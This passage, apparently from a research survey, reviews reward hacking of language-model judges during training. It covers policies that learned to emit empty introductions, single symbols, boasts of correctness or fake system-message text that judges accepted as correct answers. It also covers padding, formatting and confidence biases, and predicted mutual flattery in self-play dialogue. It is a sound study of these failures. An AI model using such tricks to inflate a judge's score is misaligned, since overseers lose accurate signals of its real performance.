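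Wang measured how far the policy had moved by the time the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. The smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats under the 3-billion-parameter judge, and the larger policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats under a 7-billion-parameter judge, though the second range comes from only two runs. These distances are all far below the 46 nats of the imaginary code, and the wrong answers that the judge accepted were still fluent. One was correct at every step until it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

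Wang used no KL penalty, so these figures don't show how far the policies could have moved under one. The errors were also in arithmetic and had little to do with style. But the pattern fits the argument, since a policy can fool a frozen reader while using ordinary language.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report a result more closely related to style in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Policies with a smaller KL budget extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. A small budget seems to favour easy changes, such as writing more. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality, so this evidence also depends on a language-model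 judge.

### When quality changes too

In the padding example, quality stays level while the score rises. Training can also improve quality for a while and then reduce it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using single responses to written instructions. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then trained the policy on a small model's scores.

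The small model's score kept rising during training. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold gain = d × (α − γ × log d)

where α sets the early gain and γ sets how quickly it wears away. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalised policy had a higher score from the small model but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Exponential tilting may explain this, because the penalty steers the policy towards whatever raises the score most for the least movement away from the starting model, and that can include exploiting the small model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues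 warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also analysed a simple case of quality plus bonus. If the two are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(b))

points of quality, where Var is the variance. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the bonus one of 0.5, then 80% of any gain in score is real. If later in training most conversations are about equally good and the standard deviation of quality shrinks to 0.2, only 14% is. Style could then take over late in training even though the judge itself had not changed.

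In this simple case, quality never falls as the score rises. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed requires that the overrated replies also be worse, or that the errors follow some other distribution. Wahi works out an exact example with five possible outputs, two faulty judges and no language model. Wahi calculates how exponential tilting changes the outputs and what happens when the judge picks the highest-scoring of several samples.

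| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average quality starts at about 0.31. Judge A overrates two rare outputs, so a light tilt mostly moves probability from a to c, and average quality rises to about 0.67. A stronger tilt raises the probability of d and e, and average quality drops to about 0.40 by β = 0.05. Judge B overrates the worst output, which is already the most common, and average quality falls from the start.

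For dialogue, this means researchers can't count on conversations improving early in training. On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, GPT-4 was already far wordier than people before any training on a judge's scores. If a judge overrates wordiness, training can reinforce it in a model like that from the start, because the model's responses are already often wordy.

### How much optimisation can a score support?

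A recent successor to the work of Gao and colleagues asks how far it is safe to push a reward model that has learned from a limited number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a gain in true quality that grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats, because ln(10) is 2.3.

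To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then chose from 8,192 pre-generated responses per prompt instead of training a policy. They did this either by taking the highest-scoring response in a sample or by exponential tilting. With both methods, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M.

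The theory describes a favourable case. The construction that reaches the predicted gain uses a reward model whose score is correct on average for whatever the policy selects. A judge that consistently prefers padding breaks that condition and could do worse. A general-purpose judge such as GPT-4 also has no obvious value for M, because it did not learn to score from a counted set of comparisons on this task.

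Could researchers instead rely on the judge's correlation with people? Choi and colleagues show that it gives only the first part of the answer. For small changes, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A × √d + B × d

where d is now the KL divergence itself. A equals √2 times the correlation between the judge and people, times the standard deviation of the human scores. B depends on how good the outputs are at the extremes of the judge's scores, with a correction when those scores are lopsided. Two judges with the same correlation can have different values of B, so one can run out of real improvement sooner.

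For GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 on SOTOPIA goal completion, the first term predicts a gain of about 0.32 standard deviations at 0.1 nats. This figure is only illustrative, since Choi and colleagues worked with ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Using both terms rather than A alone made their predictions more accurate for items outside the calibration set, including when GPT-4o was the judge. When they trained a policy, it achieved about half the gain that exponential tilting predicted at the same distance. They checked their predictions only up to 0.1 nats, while the padding example ends at 2.3 nats.

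### Two agents that learn under one judge

Self-play under a judge, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues, combines the two mechanisms. The judge keeps the words' meanings fixed, but both speakers can still adapt to each other within ordinary English. They will probably settle on habits that raise both scores, such as praising each other and agreeing early. This is a prediction from the theory, not an observed result.

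Invented scores show how a judge could pull language in a different direction. Suppose the judge gives each agent 6 points when both bargain seriously and 8 when they exchange praise and settle quickly. If only one bargains, it gets 7 and the agent offering praise gets 5. Suppose also that people would give a 6 whether both agents bargained or both praised each other.

If an agent's partner is frozen and always bargains, the agent does best by bargaining too, which earns 6 points, while praising earns 5. In self-play, the partner changes along with the agent. If the policy praises in a share p of its conversations, praising earns 5 + 3p points on average and bargaining earns 6 + p. Praising becomes the better choice once p passes one half, and from there each update makes it more common until both agents praise every time. The swapped colour words also needed both agents to change together,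 but they brought no extra reward, whereas mutual praise does because the judge overrates it.

The prediction is weaker when the goals conflict. In the camping scene, William wants to keep the blanket for himself, so agreeing early to share it would lower his goal-completion score. The prediction is stronger when the reward also includes the relationship score, as in Jiang et al. and Yu et al., because one warm exchange can raise that score for both characters. A judge that penalized excessive politeness heavily enough would remove the incentive for it.

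An outsider could easily follow such a conversation but might not get the same results by joining in. An agent that has learned to concede early because its partner always concedes back could do badly against someone who accepts the concession without conceding anything in return. Replacing the partner and the judge one at a time would help show which of them the habit depends on.

| Training set-up | Who adapts | What fixes the meaning of the words | Expected drift | Who can still read the text |
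|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for partner success, both agents learn | Speaker and listener | Only the agreement between them | Private meanings, possibly a full code | The partners, and outsiders less and less |
| Reward for partner success, frozen listener | Speaker | The listener's existing reading | The listener's peculiarities | The listener, and people where they read alike |
| Frozen judge, frozen partner | Agent | The judge's and the partner's existing readings | Whatever the judge overrates | Almost anyone who knows the language |
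| Frozen judge, self-play | Both agents | The judge's reading, where it affects the score | Shared habits that raise both scores (prediction) | Almost anyone, though private signals may remain |
| Judge retrained on the agents' conversations | Agents and judge | Nothing outside the system, unless people keep rating conversations | Overrated style or a code that the judge has learned (prediction) | Uncertain |

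## Which flaws do language-model judges have, and which does training find?

Researchers can measure how much a judge favors surface features without training a model. They change one feature of an answer, such as its length, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. Most of these tests are pairwise, meaning the judge reads two answers to one question and picks the better one. A SOTOPIA judge instead reads one whole conversation and gives it a numerical score.

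Some well-known flaws in judges matter little for training because the agent can't exploit them. Early judges, for example, often preferred an answer because of its place in the order, which the agent doesn't control. Biases about length, warmth or confidence matter more because the agent controls those features of its text.

### Length

One of the first flaws that researchers noticed in language-model judges was that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two comparable answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) credits this finding to Saito and colleagues (2023) and Dubois and colleagues (2024). Newer judges differ from one another in this preference.

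In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded on the other. The longer answer was about 2.8 times as long and added elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. A judge that never called a tie and scored +0.44 would have picked the longer answer 72% of the time. Soumik also compared plain prose answers with versions that had the same content but used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

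| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs. They could evidently detect useful extra text, but three of them also favored extra text that wasn't useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the judges might react differently to padding written by people.

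Judges released in 2026 seem to disfavor padded answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 questions with definite answers. Each question had two equally correct answers, one clearer than the other, and GPT-4-Turbo padded one of the two. Every judge was told to ignore length, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, favored padded answers and all five newer judges disfavored them. When the clearer answer was padded, each of the five changed its verdict in more than 5 of every 100 cases, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the researchers sent the same prompt twice.

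*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found little preference for length. Its bias measure stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, it used only one scoring rubric and measured bias differently from Soumik, so the figures aren't comparable. Researchers who train agents with a judge therefore can't assume that the judge will overrate long replies. Training with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge and training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 could change the length of an agent's replies in opposite directions.

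### Emotional, polite and confident tone

Lukassen and colleagues also rewrote one answer in each of 150 pairs in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. They tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. A typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Emotional tone also biased language-model judges, and it biased those from 2026 at least as much as those from 2024.

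The questions were about maths and science, where a fearful or cheerful solution is out of place, so this result doesn't show that judges dislike warmth in a conversation. A warm remark after a quarrel may be what a character should say. GPT-4-Turbo may also have made the answers less clear when it rewrote them. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the wording mattered as well as the emotion. Neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Soumik tested stock politeness, such as thanking the other person in every turn, on its own.

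The main finding on confident tone is that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty, while people don't. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research for this, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists the same penalty. This may be the judge bias most closely linked to easy promises. Suppose one seller promises to deliver the car on Friday and another says that Friday is likely but depends on the garage. A judge with this bias could score the first seller higher even if the second is more honest.

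Appeals to authority have less consistent effects. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites work in which such appeals inflated scores, while Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models penalised answers with invented citations. Adding such a citation to the better answer lowered a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 41%. Some of the citations were implausible, so part of the penalty may have been justified.

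### Formatting

Four of the five judges in Soumik's test strongly preferred markdown, even though the content was the same. To check whether the judges were overrating markdown or sharing a human preference, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose it 53% of the time. With only two human raters, the size of the difference is uncertain.

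Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the preference from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The SOTOPIA judge also writes out its reasoning before it scores, but these results suggest that reasoning alone wouldn't remove such a preference. An agent could start presenting its offers as bulleted lists in a negotiation, though it is unlikely to use headings when arguing over a blanket.

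### Text like the judge's own

A judge may favour its own answers because it overrates them or because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by subtracting a more reliable "gold" judgement from the judge's score for its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

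*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judges that apply written criteria, as the SOTOPIA judge does. It used answers from twelve models and measured bias with a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours its own answers. Judges might favour their own answers because the text is familiar, so the study measured familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a judge finds the text probable. Among the quarter of answers most familiar to the judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the programming tasks, it reached 1.88 for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own.

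*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a general self-preference. Judges rated selections instead of generated text, which removed most differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a selection was labelled as the judge's own and fell when it was labelled as another's, whoever had made it. A judge that scores training conversations normally sees no such label, so this effect shouldn't influence the agent. Judges may still prefer familiar wording, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

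A judge's preference for its own answers could extend to those of similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges favour models that behave like them. An agent from the same model family as its judge might then start training with a style that the judge already overrates.

### Tests on whole conversations

Few controlled tests of style use multi-turn dialogue. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) notes that researchers increasingly use language models to judge such dialogue, and it lists wordiness and self-preference among these judges' known biases. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured length bias in spoken multi-turn dialogues and found +17.3% for language-model judges and +12.9% for people. People therefore shared much of the judges' preference for longer responses, and only the 4.4-point difference counts as overrating.

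*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares judges' ratings with participants' own reports of how successful a conversation was. This is a good check of overall accuracy, but it doesn't show how much a particular habit adds to the score. To measure that, researchers could add stock politeness to a finished negotiation, keep the offers and outcome the same, and have both people and the judge score the two versions.

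### A policy that wrote only introductions

A judge can give a bad habit lower scores on average and still be unsafe to train on. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six judges on eleven kinds of biased text, with each judge scoring one answer at a time. The strongest judges generally scored the biased versions lower than the clean ones. But fine-tuning a model on biased answers that had scored highly made its performance significantly worse. Choosing training answers by their high scores keeps the biased ones that still scored well, so the average penalty offers limited protection.

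Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme exception in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy on reasoning questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, a correct reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had learned to write a short, generic introduction to a solution and then stop. The judge consistently marked these introductions as correct.

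These responses contained no solution, so the judge was clearly wrong. Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses, including introductions and bare punctuation, on several judges. On one broad set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, Llama 3 70B 66%, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. A larger judge was not always safer, since the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%.

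These percentages describe only the judge, so they can't explain why the policy learned to produce introductions rather than some other empty response that the judge also accepted.

### Predicting the flaw before training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed that the answer depends on the policy too. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They call the expected number of such cases per training step the pattern's exposure:

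exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of responses per step (256 in their experiments), p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern.

From this they derived three hypotheses:

- The policy will first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure, and neither p nor a alone will predict this as well.
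- Exploitation will be more likely on hard problems, where an accepted trick may be the only rewarded response in its group.
- Making a pattern more common before training will make exploitation more likely.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on maths problems using GRPO and no KL penalty. The judges compared its answers with reference answers. The researchers tested 14 kinds of empty or deceptive response, including unsupported claims of correctness and text made to look like a system message.

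The untouched policy almost never produced the 14 patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fitted one, and it exploited none of them in the control runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the amounts rotated across three versions of the policy so that the same judge could be tested on policies with different habits. They then recorded the exposure scores and trained each policy for 300 steps.

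A pattern counted as exploited when the frequency of wrong answers that fit the pattern and that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2.

Replacing about a quarter of the examples with tricks is unrealistic, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. The predicted pattern won all six times, each time within the predicted range of steps. Three of the runs were as follows:

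| Judge | Pattern | Starting frequency | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof without any working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A single symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A generic introduction | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
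| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of proof without any working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The results also supported the hypothesis about hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. GRPO's way of calculating advantages explains why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

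√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and about 0.7 on easy ones. As a result, training reinforced the same trick more than twice as strongly on hard problems, where honest attempts usually failed.

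The third hypothesis had weaker support. Exploitation became more frequent as the researchers planted more examples of a pattern, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the main comparison, the judge's acceptance rate alone already predicted well whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all, scoring 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including exposure raised the score to 0.974. Exposure had a larger advantage in predicting which pattern would come first.

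Other predictions failed outright. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern and predicted what the policy would exploit instead, and they were right in three. In the fourth, they wrongly expected it to exploit text that imitated a system message. Such text was common, but the judge accepted it on 30% of problems, compared with 26% for the policy's ordinary responses, so being common gave it little advantage. A run with a new judge showed no exploitation, even though its highest exposure exceeded the level at which exploitation had occurred in other runs.

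Exposure also didn't predict what happened after the first pattern took hold. In the run where the single symbol took hold first, generic introductions crossed the threshold 10 steps later and had replaced the symbol by step 300. Once most responses in a group follow the same pattern, those responses no longer score above the group's average. Another pattern can still become more common if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still sometimes produces it.

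Newer judges may be less prone to these particular flaws. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, still accepted a single symbol on 85% of problems but rejected nearly everything else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Does a better judge slow the process?

Exploitation may depend on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. If so, the same judge would become easier to fool as the policy improved. Wang tested this against the alternative that exploitation depends on the judge's own skill. Wang's judges, unlike those in Lyu and colleagues' runs, saw no reference answer.

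Wang measured the judge's skill with AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The capability gap was

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The study covered 12 combinations of policy and judge. Some had similar gaps but different judges, which is what a test of the two explanations needs.

In one comparison that Wang had specified in advance, a small policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 2.40, while a larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49. The first judge's rate of accepting wrong answers got halfway from its starting value to 100% about 3.5 times sooner than the second's, although it should have taken at least as long if the gap determined the speed. A second planned comparison had a result in the same direction.

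More skilled judges, as measured by AUC, also tended to end up accepting fewer additional wrong answers from the policy (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap correlated more weakly with this outcome (−0.30), and the interval included zero. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't establish that the two correlations differed, so the evidence favours the judge's skill without ruling out the gap.

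A test on new judges didn't settle the question. Wang chose a measure of the judge other than AUC, fixed its predictions, and then trained policies against three judges without looking at the results. The measure put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order. AUC got all three right, but a random ordering would do that one time in six. Only one combination paired a policy with a smaller judge. That judge came from another model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy, so the test couldn't show what happens when the policy is clearly stronger than the judge.

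Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Across families, size poorly predicted how easily a judge was fooled. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final level on Wang's scale from 0 to 1 was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. But in Zhao and colleagues' work, the largest Qwen judge accepted far more empty responses than a smaller one. A larger judge may be better at spotting faulty arithmetic but no better at rejecting text that contains no arithmetic.

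Wang also tested whether the training method could work with a better reward. When a program rewarded only correct answers, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge was probably why that policy hadn't improved before. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve with either reward.

The wrong answers that fooled the judges weren't padded. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, they averaged 124 tokens, while the wrong answers it caught averaged 146. Wang examined 220 answers that had fooled a judge and found that 127 used a wrong plan and in 54 the first error was in arithmetic. Training did sometimes change the style of answers. In several runs with a Llama judge, the model stopped using the marker it had learned to put before the final answer and adopted wording common in Llama's own answers. The model kept the marker in all eight runs with the Qwen judge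 of the same size. The difference might reflect the judges' preference for familiar text, but the marker also disappeared in some runs with other judges.

### What should carry over to dialogue

The training experiments in Zhao et al., Lyu et al. and Wang et al. all used single-turn reasoning tasks. Lyu et al. and Wang et al. also trained small policies without a KL penalty. None of the studies trained an agent to negotiate, comfort or persuade anyone, so applying their results to dialogue is an inference.

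The result most likely to carry over is that training needs an existing pattern to reinforce. The tilting formula implies the same, because it multiplies the probabilities that the starting model already has. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns, but language models already produce polite padding. *Bias Beneath the Tone* (Bodara, Mushfiq and Siddiqui, 2025) reports that they can sound overly polite or cheerful even when the situation calls for neutrality. In the conversations with a digital assistant generated for that study, tone was consistently skewed even in the set meant to be neutral. GPT-4's long turns in SOTOPIA also suggest that models pad their replies without planted patterns.

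Lyu and colleagues also used a refined score that takes the average response into account:

p × (a − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

Here q is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. For a judge that gives points instead of a yes or no, the equivalent is the pattern's frequency times how far it scores above average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In an invented example, an agent pads 5% of its conversations, these score half a point above average, and the standard deviation is 1 point, so the result is 0.025. The boast in the first row of the table comes to about 0.02, and the policy exploited it by step 60, though the number of steps would differ in another training setup. A small scoring advantage can therefore matter as much as a large one if the pattern it rewards is more common.

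GRPO can also magnify a small bonus. Suppose four equally good conversations score 8, 8, 8 and 9, with the extra point going to one that ends in a stock expression of thanks. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that conversation an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same if all the score differences were ten times larger. A bias too weak to change many pairwise verdicts could therefore still steer training when the conversations are otherwise equal.

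The takeovers suggest that politeness could increase in stages. Once nearly every conversation contains thanks, including them no longer raises a conversation's score above the average, so only a phrase that the judge scores even higher can spread.

Empty introductions seem less likely to succeed in dialogue because the partner has to respond to what the agent says. Mia won't get half the blanket by announcing that she will argue for it. Any change in length could also go in either direction. A judge that gives padding lower scores would make it rarer by the same mechanism, but firm promises could still become more common if that judge also gave honest doubt lower scores.

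## Do people see the same improvement as the judge?

The experiments on exploited judges used reasoning tasks, where a correct answer exposes the judge's mistakes, but a quarrel between friends has no correct answer to check against. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* raises the question of whether agents trained on SOTOPIA learn social inference or only "shortcut utterances" that raise the score. Either could produce a higher score, so people have to rate the conversations too. Two SOTOPIA studies, which share three authors, included human ratings.

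### Imitating conversations that GPT-4 rated highly

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues started with the open model Mistral-7B. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks, and ten pairs of characters played each task. At first GPT-4 played both characters. It also judged the conversations for goal completion, and Mistral learned to imitate those with high scores. Then two copies of the trained Mistral talked to each other, and the model imitated the top 20% of its own conversations on each task.

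Each agent talked to a frozen GPT-3.5 on SOTOPIA's 14 hard tasks, with two pairs of characters per task. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations. Two people rated each conversation without knowing which character GPT-3.5 had played. The researchers discarded ratings with poor explanations or strong disagreement, such as a gap of more than 5 points on goal completion, and collected new ones. Such disagreement alone affected about 20% of the data and was more common in weaker conversations.

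| Agent | Judge's goal score | Human goal score | Judge–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Mistral after imitating its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Mistral after imitating GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Mistral after imitating GPT-4, then itself | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted only | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

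From the untrained model to the best one, the judge's score rose by 2.46 points and the human score by 1.40, a little over half as much. Most of the growth in the gap between the two scores came from training the model to imitate GPT-4, which raised the judge's score by 1.57 points and the human score by 0.66. Then training that model to imitate its own best conversations raised the two scores by similar amounts, 0.89 and 0.74.

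The judge's scores differed from people's by enough to reverse a ranking. The judge rated the model trained only to imitate GPT-4 0.61 points above GPT-3.5, while people rated it 0.53 points below. The judge also rated the best model almost as high as GPT-4, while people rated it nearly a point below GPT-4.

The way training conversations were selected is a more likely explanation for the gap than GPT-4 overrating text that resembles its own. GPT-4's own conversations had a gap of 0.64, about half that of the model that imitated them. Choosing conversations by their goal score picks overrated ones along with successful ones, and the agent learns from both. A small model may also copy how GPT-4 sounds when it succeeds without copying what made it succeed.

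People saw more improvement than the judge did in believability, relationship and social rules. Their believability ratings rose by 2.05 points, from 5.25 to 7.30, while the judge's rose by only 0.96. Averaged over all seven dimensions, the gap between the judge's ratings and people's was 0.84 before training and 0.85 after it. Overrating therefore grew on only some dimensions. It grew most on goal completion, which Wang and colleagues had used to select the training conversations, and second most on knowledge.

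The trained agent's partner, GPT-3.5, gained even more. Its goal score from human raters rose from 2.98 when it talked to the untrained model to 5.55 when it talked to the best trained one. Wang and colleagues infer that the two sides agreed more often and both got more of what they wanted. The trained agent may also have conceded a lot, since it finished 1.26 points behind GPT-3.5, whereas GPT-4 finished 1.61 points ahead of the same partner. If the judge scores any friendly agreement as a success for both sides, it would overrate an agent that concedes too much, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

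With 28 conversations per agent, these differences are all uncertain. The human gain of 1.40 on goal completion narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), although the gain on the seven-dimension average was clear. The significance tests compared human scores between agents and didn't test whether the gap had grown. The judge also scored a larger set of 140 conversations on the same tasks, and its estimate of the improvement there was only 1.50 points, from 3.84 to 5.34. The steady rise in the gap from 0.36 to 1.42 is suggestive, but the size of that rise could easily change with another sample.

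### Rewarding each utterance

*Sotopia-RL* moves from imitation to reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters. To calculate a reward for each utterance, they then multiplied the share of the credit GPT-4o gave it by the conversation's score. They did this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, rescaled each result to between 0 and 1, and averaged the three. An utterance with rescaled results of 0.9 for goal completion, 0.6 for relationship and 0.3 for knowledge would get a reward of 0.6.

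A second copy of Qwen learned to predict these rewards for use during training. GRPO treated each turn as a separate decision. For each turn, the policy wrote 16 candidate utterances and the second copy scored them.

Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's utterance rewards with those of four human annotators on 20 conversations. GPT-4o's rewards correlated with the annotators' at 0.64 to 0.77, and the annotators' rewards correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. They also trained agents with other versions of the reward. The scores below are GPT-4o's goal completion scores on the hard tasks, with the imitation-only model as the partner.

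| Reward used in training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.76 |
| Goal, same reward for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Goal, all credit to one utterance | 6.64 |
| Goal, one score divided among the utterances | 6.74 |
| Goal, separate share for each utterance | 7.21 |
| Relationship alone | 7.24 |
| Knowledge alone | 6.93 |
| Believability alone | 6.93 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |
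| Goal, relationship, knowledge and believability | 6.30 |

Rewarding every utterance equally made the agent worse than imitation alone, presumably because it reinforced pointless turns along with useful ones. The full method's score also fell, from 7.81 to 6.69, when GPT-4o assigned rewards based on only the preceding turns instead of the whole conversation.

Across all 90 SOTOPIA tasks, the judge's average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the full method. The reward included knowledge but no penalty for leaking a secret, so the agent may have learned to exchange information too freely.

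### People barely noticed the last step

People then rated three of the trained agents, including a version of Qwen trained with the older *SOTOPIA-π* recipe, on 28 conversations each from the hard tasks. The four raters, all from the research team, first practised on five examples and agreed on a score for each. Two raters then scored each conversation without knowing which method had produced which character.

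| Training | Judge's goal score | Human goal score | Judge–human gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* recipe | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

Moving from the older recipe to the goal reward raised people's ratings by 0.39 points and the judge's by 0.37. Moving from there to the full method raised the judge's ratings by another 0.60 points, but people's by only 0.09. The judge's overrating therefore grew by about half a point when relationship and knowledge were added to the reward.

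Yu and colleagues argue that the improvement isn't reward hacking, because it holds up with other judges, other partners and people. They rescored the agents with GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen2.5-72B as well as GPT-4o, and the full method beat both imitation alone and the goal reward alone under all five judges. With GPT-4o as the judge, it also beat imitation alone with each of five partners, by between 0.17 points with Claude and 1.48 with GPT-4o. The human score was also 0.48 points higher than with the older recipe.

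This is good evidence that the agent learned more than how to do well with one partner. The goal-only agent did worse on the same test, scoring 0.43 points below the imitation-only model with DeepSeek-v3 as the partner and 0.08 below it with Qwen2.5-72B. Adding relationship and knowledge therefore seems to have made the agent's performance depend less on its partner. The human comparison couldn't have detected this benefit because it used only one partner.

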